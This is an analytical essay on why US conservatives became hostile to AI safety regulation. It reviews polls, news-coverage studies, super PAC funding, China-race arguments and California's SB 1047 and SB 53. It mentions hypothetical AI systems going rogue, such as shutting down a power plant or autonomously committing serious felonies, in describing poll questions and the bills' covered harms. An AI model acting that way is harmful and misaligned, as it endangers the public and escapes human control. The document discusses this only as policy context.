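The Institute for Family Studies ran three polls in 2025 on blocking state AI laws, in June (1,000 people), September (2,000) and November (1,000). Each time, large majorities in both parties opposed blocking them. In September the institute also asked whether companies should be "prohibited from deploying A.I. chatbots that engage in sexual conversations with minors". People said yes by nine to one, but that is weak evidence of their views on catastrophic risk.

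*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, January 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 people, in a national sample and in six states, five of them Republican. Asked which description came closest to their view of AI, 36% of voters chose "a big threat", 35% "concerning", 21% "intriguing" and 8% "exciting".

Toscano and Stone also asked voters when AI companies should face "major financial fines or penalties". Some 70% wanted them if an AI gave instructions to a terrorist, and 69% if one went rogue and shut down a power plant. Only 43% wanted them if an AI gave a student incorrect study help. Support tended to be slightly higher in the Republican states than nationally. They also found strong support for regulating AI more generally among both Trump-aligned and Harris-aligned voters.

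They then ran an experiment in which each person read about one imaginary candidate, with a randomly chosen party and position on AI, and said whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Trump voters favoured Republicans who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, they said they were less likely to vote for Republicans who wanted to block state AI laws. In Democratic states, however, Republican voters favoured Republicans who wanted to block those laws, which contradicts Toscano and Stone's claim that "absolutely no pro-AI positions" win votes.

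The institute campaigns against blocking state laws, so it had an interest in these results, although some respondents complained that the questions favoured the industry. A more important limitation is that voters were choosing penalties for harm that had already happened. The survey had no questions about whether the government should test models before release or about moderating speech.

*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, by the political communication researchers Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), comes closer to separating the kinds of safety. They surveyed 1,756 Americans in the first week of March 2024, starting eight days after Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people, and 1,800 Germans later that month. Participants rated how important several criteria were to them "when choosing AI-enabled services", from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important).

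The table gives the American averages. The last column uses the researchers' estimates to compare the most conservative people with the most liberal, if they were alike in party, age, sex and other respects:

| Criterion | Average | Conservatives compared with liberals |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and reliable results | 6.02 | about 0.3 lower |
| Measures against "illegal, dangerous, or harmful content" | 5.65 | about 0.2 lower, which could be chance |
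| Efforts to reduce bias and ensure "fairness and equity" | 5.54 | about 0.7 lower |
| Encouraging "positive societal values" | 4.55 | about 0.1 higher, which could be chance |

Even at the height of the Gemini affair, conservative Americans cared about preventing dangerous content almost as much as liberals did. They cared noticeably less about reducing bias. Safety ratings differed much more by sex than by ideology, with women's about 0.7 points higher than men's. Strong supporters of free speech were no less interested in safety measures than other Americans.

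This is only tentative evidence that conservatives can tell the two subjects apart, because the estimates for safety and bias are uncertain enough that the true gaps between left and right might be similar. The safety question is also open to the same confusion, since "harmful content" could mean bomb-making instructions or a rude joke. Respondents who wanted to block the instructions but allow the joke had no way to say so. In Germany, people on the right also gave safety measures slightly lower ratings, so a small gap between left and right need not be due to anything specific to American politics.

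### Extinction and woke AI in conservative news

Conservative news outlets have covered both subjects. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected articles from January 2022 to October 2024, including 7,893 from 69 American outlets. They used GPT-4o to summarise the harms each article described and sort them into seven categories. They classified the outlets' political leanings using ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check.

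Discrimination and toxic content came up in 36.1% of articles from outlets rated as right-wing and 24.9% of those from left-wing ones, but the two groups described different victims. Right-wing outlets wrote about Gemini's images of the founding fathers and chatbots skewed against conservatives, while left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage software that rejected Black applicants and a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Right-wing outlets also wrote more about people misusing AI, including government efforts to "make AI woke".

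When covering the safety of AI systems themselves, the right-wing outlets concentrated on extinction and loss of control. Left-wing outlets were more likely to discuss unreliability, such as chatbot guardrails that break easily. Allaham and colleagues found politicised language in the coverage of discrimination, misuse and misinformation, but not in the coverage of system safety. A regular reader of conservative news before the 2024 election could therefore have read about woke chatbots and human extinction as two separate dangers.

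It is harder to say how often this happened. Right-wing outlets supplied only about 460 of the American articles, and the sample left out anything behind a paywall. The quotations about extinction are illustrations, so they don't show how common such stories were. The researchers' categories also separated extinction from discrimination by design, so an article that blamed both on the same progressive programmers would have had the two harms recorded separately.

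In *Woke AI is a big threat to free speech*, Hansen (2026) analysed how Fox News had discussed AI risk since ChatGPT came out. She found that the network presented it mainly as a Chinese threat to the nation, as overreach by "the Left", and as something for individuals to handle themselves. She calls this combination a "red-techno scare", a new form of anti-communism.

Only the theme of left-wing overreach resembles the confusion between AI safety and content moderation. The theme of a Chinese threat gives viewers a different reason to oppose limits on American companies, and the emphasis on individual responsibility gives them a reason to think regulation is unnecessary. Hansen's method depends on interpretation, and she is open about her political aims, so another researcher might group the same broadcasts differently. Her findings are also compatible with those of Allaham and colleagues,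 since a network can report warnings of extinction without making them one of its main themes.

Neither study shows that news coverage changed anyone's opinion. Conservatives may distrust AI regulation because of what they see on Fox, or Fox may cover the subject in a way that suits what its viewers already think. The polls can't settle this either, because none of them recorded what people watched or followed the same people over time. Researchers could run an experiment, describing one testing programme to a random half of a group of conservatives as "AI safety" and to the other half as a check on whether models can help build weapons. If the first half liked it much less, the phrase itself would account for some of the opposition.

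## Other explanations for the right's hostility to AI safety

Some conservatives would probably oppose AI safety even if nobody had confused it with content moderation. Investors can lose money when governments restrict their companies. Many Republicans dislike regulation in general, or fear that regulating AI would help China. Many of the people who warn about AI catastrophe also have allies and donors on the left.

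These causes can act together, but they should produce different complaints. If confusion about the word "safety" drives the hostility, opponents of a law on catastrophic risk should complain about censorship or bias even when the law covers neither. If they are protecting profits or worried about China, they should complain about costs, lawsuits and falling behind China. Two California bills, SB 1047 and SB 53, allow a rough test because both concerned catastrophic risk and neither regulated what a chatbot may say.

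### Investors and companies

Laws on advanced AI can force a company to pay for tests and audits, delay a product, or face lawsuits. An investor in many AI companies has reason to fight such laws, whatever they think of chatbots' politics.

Four people gave nearly all the money that Leading the Future raised in 2025. The group is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 to campaign for light regulation of AI and a national rulebook that would override state laws. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists $50.1 million in contributions by the end of 2025. Marc Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each, which was all but $100,000 of the total. By March 2026 Andreessen and Horowitz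 had doubled their gifts and supplied about two-thirds of the total, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026).

By February 2026 Leading the Future had given $10 million each to its Republican arm, American Mission, and its Democratic arm, Think Big. Fortune (2025) reported that one of the group's two leaders had worked for the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer and the other for the Republican Mitt Romney.

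Leading the Future's biggest fight was in a Democratic congressional primary in New York, against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's RAISE Act on advanced AI. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that the group spent more than $8.1 million against him. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show that voters rejected it.

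This is good evidence that financial interests can make a law on catastrophic risk a target without confusion about the word "safety". But it doesn't explain why the hostility was stronger on the right, since the same donors paid for campaigns in both parties. Leading the Future also began a month after Trump signed his order on "woke AI", so its spending can't have caused the earlier attacks, although Andreessen had been arguing against AI safety since 2023.

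There is also little sign that the money won voters over. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional races, and most of the Republicans they backed in the closest races lost, whichever side the money came from. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

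### The race with China

If two countries are racing to build a technology with military uses and only one stops for safety tests, it may fall behind. Someone who believes this can take catastrophic risk seriously and still oppose American rules, because they might see a Chinese lead as the greater danger.

Cruz, Trump and other Republicans have made this argument throughout the dispute, but Democrats have made it too. In a letter opposing SB 1047, the California representatives Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote that America's lead over China was "by no means guaranteed". Neither objected to progressive values in AI, so the argument evidently doesn't depend on that objection.

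The argument is more persuasive the more a rule would slow companies down. It is strong against a pause that binds only American companies, but much weaker against a duty to publish a safety plan. Some safety rules would help preserve a lead. SB 1047 would have required developers to put protections against theft in place before they started training a model, and a rival that steals a finished model avoids the cost of building one.

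Competition with China doesn't easily explain the White House's hostility to Anthropic. Amodei wanted tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China than the administration did, which should have made him an ally of anyone whose main concern was staying ahead of China. Defenders of chip sales reply that the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. This disagreement over strategy is real, but it hardly explains why Anthropic was called "woke".

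### Distrust of regulators and experts

Republicans were less keen than Democrats on regulating AI before most people had heard of chatbots. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports a survey of 129 state legislators from late 2021 and early 2022. In it, 67% of the Democrats favored formal government regulation, compared with only 38% of the Republicans. Most of the other Republicans preferred looser oversight, and 8% wanted the industry to regulate itself. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely to support building the government's own AI expertise, which is what the AI Safety Institute was later set up to do.

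The evidence that Republicans distrust experts is weaker. When asked whom lawmakers should listen to on AI in general, Republicans ranked academics third on average and Democrats ranked them second. When asked about ethics or security, the two parties ranked academics about the same. The parties differed more on private companies, which Republicans ranked one standard deviation higher than Democrats did.

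The legislators disagreed much less about whether AI was risky. About 70% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats said its social and ethical risks were a major concern, rather than something easy to deal with. The parties also didn't differ significantly on whether to start regulating at once, which 65% of all the legislators favoured. Only about 2% of the invited legislators responded, so small differences mean little.

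A general dislike of regulation can explain why Republicans promised to repeal Biden's order, but not why Hawley and Bannon want the government to test or approve models before companies release them. It also fits badly with Trump's July 2025 order, because people who distrust regulators on principle would presumably not want federal officials to judge whether a chatbot is truthful.

### Donors, staff and allies

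Politicians and voters often judge an unfamiliar policy by who supports it. Republicans who looked into the AI safety movement would find many people they already opposed.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on nonprofits and grants about existential risk. The money helped people who shared the donors' concerns find work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Two of the movement's most influential donors, Jaan Tallinn and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, were early investors in Anthropic. Moskovitz has also given heavily to Democrats, and Anthropic later hired several former Biden officials. Sacks, who has left the White House and started an AI super PAC of his own, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's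 dislike of AI.

The official list of SB 53's supporters shows similar ties. It includes the California Democratic Party, several labour unions and a branch of the progressive group Indivisible, alongside organisations devoted to catastrophic risk such as the Future of Life Institute (California Senate Rules Committee, 2025). A Republican who read only this list could reasonably have thought the bill was a Democratic project.

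Someone could understand the research and still be hostile for this reason. Krishnan complained in 2025 that the AI safety lobby had allied itself with the left, and that coalition did partly exist. But ties to the left don't put off every conservative. Bannon and Glenn Beck endorsed a declaration of AI policy priorities along with Ralph Nader and Bernie Sanders, according to the Future of Life Institute. Objections to Moskovitz's donations also have no bearing on whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

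Hickok, who leads a group concerned with fairness and accountability in AI, told the Inquirer that money from both sides had polarised the subject. She said policymakers now treated AI safety as something to either embrace or resist, at a time when AI's effects on civil rights needed more attention.

The explanation may differ from one Republican to another. In *AIPolitics 19*, the political scientist Saunders divides the party's leading figures on AI into accelerationists, national security hawks, and populists who are angry about electricity bills and data centres. The accelerationists have reasons to oppose almost any limit on AI, and the hawks have reasons to oppose limits that might help China, but the populists may want more regulation. Saunders acknowledges that he relies on the behaviour of a few prominent people because there is little polling on Republican opponents of AI. He expects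 the public to fit AI into existing party disputes rather than form new camps around it.

### How a new issue becomes partisan

Jacobson and her colleagues offer a theory of how that happens. They wanted to know why some early state laws on AI won support from both parties while others split them. They name four things that can trigger a partisan reaction:

- how people define the problem
- which policy tool they propose
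- who takes part in the debate
- which existing policy area they attach the issue to

By a policy area, or "subsystem", they mean a field such as criminal justice or education, with its own interest groups and favoured solutions, and often with settled party positions. AI could belong to several of these, so campaigners can look for the one where their proposal will meet the least resistance. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping". They studied laws in three states:

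| Law | Main subject of debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019: software that assesses defendants before trial | Racial bias, then transparency | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019: AI review of video job interviews | Telling applicants and getting their consent | Support from both parties |
| Illinois, 2021: an amendment on AI in hiring | Reporting applicants' race | Some Republicans opposed |
| Colorado, 2021: AI in insurance pricing | Racial discrimination | Party-line |
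| Colorado, 2022: facial recognition | Several risks, including discrimination | Some Republicans in favour |

Idaho is the most revealing case because the debate over its bill shifted from bias to transparency. Supporters first warned that the software could introduce racial bias, and opponents replied that no such bias existed. The bill's Republican sponsor, Greg Chaney, then argued that people should at least be able to "see inside the black box". Legislators removed a requirement to show that the software was free from bias but kept the public's right to inspect it. The Republican-dominated legislature passed this version unanimously.

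Financial interests also influenced the Idaho bill. Companies that sell bail insurance stood to lose business if courts used the software to release more defendants without bail. The head of their trade association was central to drafting the bill and testified for it.

The theory suggests how confusion about AI safety could have done political damage. Biden's order attached it to racial equity, and Cruz attached it to the censorship of social media. The parties already had opposing positions on both, so a Republican could react to AI safety much as he would to any other proposal about race or speech, without learning what the researchers did. Cruz's letter also suggests that subsystem shopping is useful to people who want to defeat a policy. Britain's government did the reverse when it renamed its institute and presented the work as a matter of security.

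But the same theory is compatible with the rival explanations. Republicans' dislike of formal regulation is a reaction to the policy tool, and their suspicion of effective altruists and Biden officials is a reaction to the people involved. The study can't show which trigger matters most, because Colorado's two laws differed in the problem, the tool, the witnesses and the policy area. Six academics supported the facial recognition bill in 2022, while none had testified on the insurance bill the year before. Some Republicans voted for the facial recognition bill even though racial discrimination was part of the debate, so a mention of bias doesn't always split the parties.

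The evidence is also old and mostly about other harms. Jacobson and colleagues studied laws from 2019 to 2022 on matters such as privacy, transparency and discrimination, not on AI that might kill thousands of people. They looked only at bills that passed, so they could have missed bills that failed because of a partisan fight.

### SB 1047 and its opponents

SB 1047, which the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, is a better test because it was about catastrophes. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) sets out the "critical harms" it covered as of June:

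- mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same level of harm from an AI system that, acting on its own, did something that would be a serious or violent felony if a person did it
- other threats to public safety of similar severity

Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut down models they controlled, and eventually hire outside auditors. The bill had no rules about biased or offensive answers, and its only ban on discrimination concerned the prices companies charged for their models and computing power, and who could buy access. The committee's analysis of the bill did open with a letter from AI company employees that mentioned inequality and misinformation alongside human extinction, which an opponent could have taken as a sign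 of "woke AI".

Business groups opposed the bill for other reasons. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), a coalition objected that developers could be liable for what other people did with their models. It compared this to making an engine designer guarantee that nobody would build a dangerous car with the engine. It also warned that the bill was vague, would discourage companies from releasing models for others to modify, and would make it easier for other countries to dominate AI. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate AI and that the bill would cause companies to leave California.

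The coalition's alert didn't mention censorship or political bias. It cited the US AI Safety Institute's draft guidance, which Biden's order had called for, as proof that the federal government was already acting. Three months later, Cruz attacked what was apparently the same guidance, calling it a product of improper foreign influence. The coalition was trying to keep its members from being sued and was hardly hostile to "AI safety" as a label.

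The assembly committee thought some of these fears were exaggerated. Its analysts wrote that developers would need to be able to shut down only the models they controlled, and that the required risk assessments broadly matched what companies already claimed to do. Their argument about costs was reasonable, but the worry about liability was harder to dismiss because nobody could predict what a court would consider an unreasonable risk.

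Several of the bill's most prominent critics were Democrats. Lofgren and Eshoo argued that the science of testing models was too immature to support such a strict law, and that governments should instead control the physical materials needed for weapons. They also complained that the bill focused on "speculative misuse" rather than existing harms such as scams and fake pornography. CalChamber (2024) noted that AI researchers from Stanford and several other California universities had also written letters opposing the bill.

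Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security. He also faulted it for ignoring whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Laws on algorithmic bias usually cover those situations, so Newsom's complaint was partly that the bill focused too much on catastrophe.

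Republicans were not united against SB 1047. Only one state senator voted no in May, and FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists the Republicans Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis among the 48 assembly members who voted yes.

This shows that a bill on catastrophic risk could provoke powerful opposition without anyone calling it woke, but it is weaker evidence about what conservatives believed. The business groups needed to persuade a Democratic legislature and governor, so they had no reason to complain about progressive values even if some of their members did so in private. The language could be harsher outside the official letters. Brookings (2024) noted that people had described the bill as everything from "light-touch" to "authoritarian".

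### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom sought advice from a group of experts co-led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had criticised SB 1047. Wiener used the group's report to write a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025. It still concerned catastrophes, defined as events causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But it dropped the compulsory shutdown mechanism, the outside audits and the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. It mainly required the largest developers to disclose how they handled the danger and to report serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there was an imminent threat.

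All eight registered opponents of SB 53 were business groups that had also opposed SB 1047, at least unless it was amended. The state senate passed an early version of SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 in May 2025, and every Republican who voted supported it. That vote doesn't show Republican support for the duties to publish safety plans and report incidents, because the assembly added those later. The assembly passed the stronger version by 45 votes to 7.

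The two bills dealt with the same kind of danger, and neither regulated what chatbots say. They differed mainly in how much they demanded of companies. Costs and policy tools therefore explain Newsom's decision to veto one and sign the other much better than confusion with content moderation does.

Accusations of "woke AI" came later, from Washington, when Sacks attacked Anthropic after it had endorsed SB 53. One would expect this if confusion, or a deliberate appeal to it, was driving the hostility. The word "equitable" appears in the bill's official summary only in connection with a public computing cluster for researchers. But Sacks's first complaint, six days before he mentioned woke AI, was about regulatory capture.
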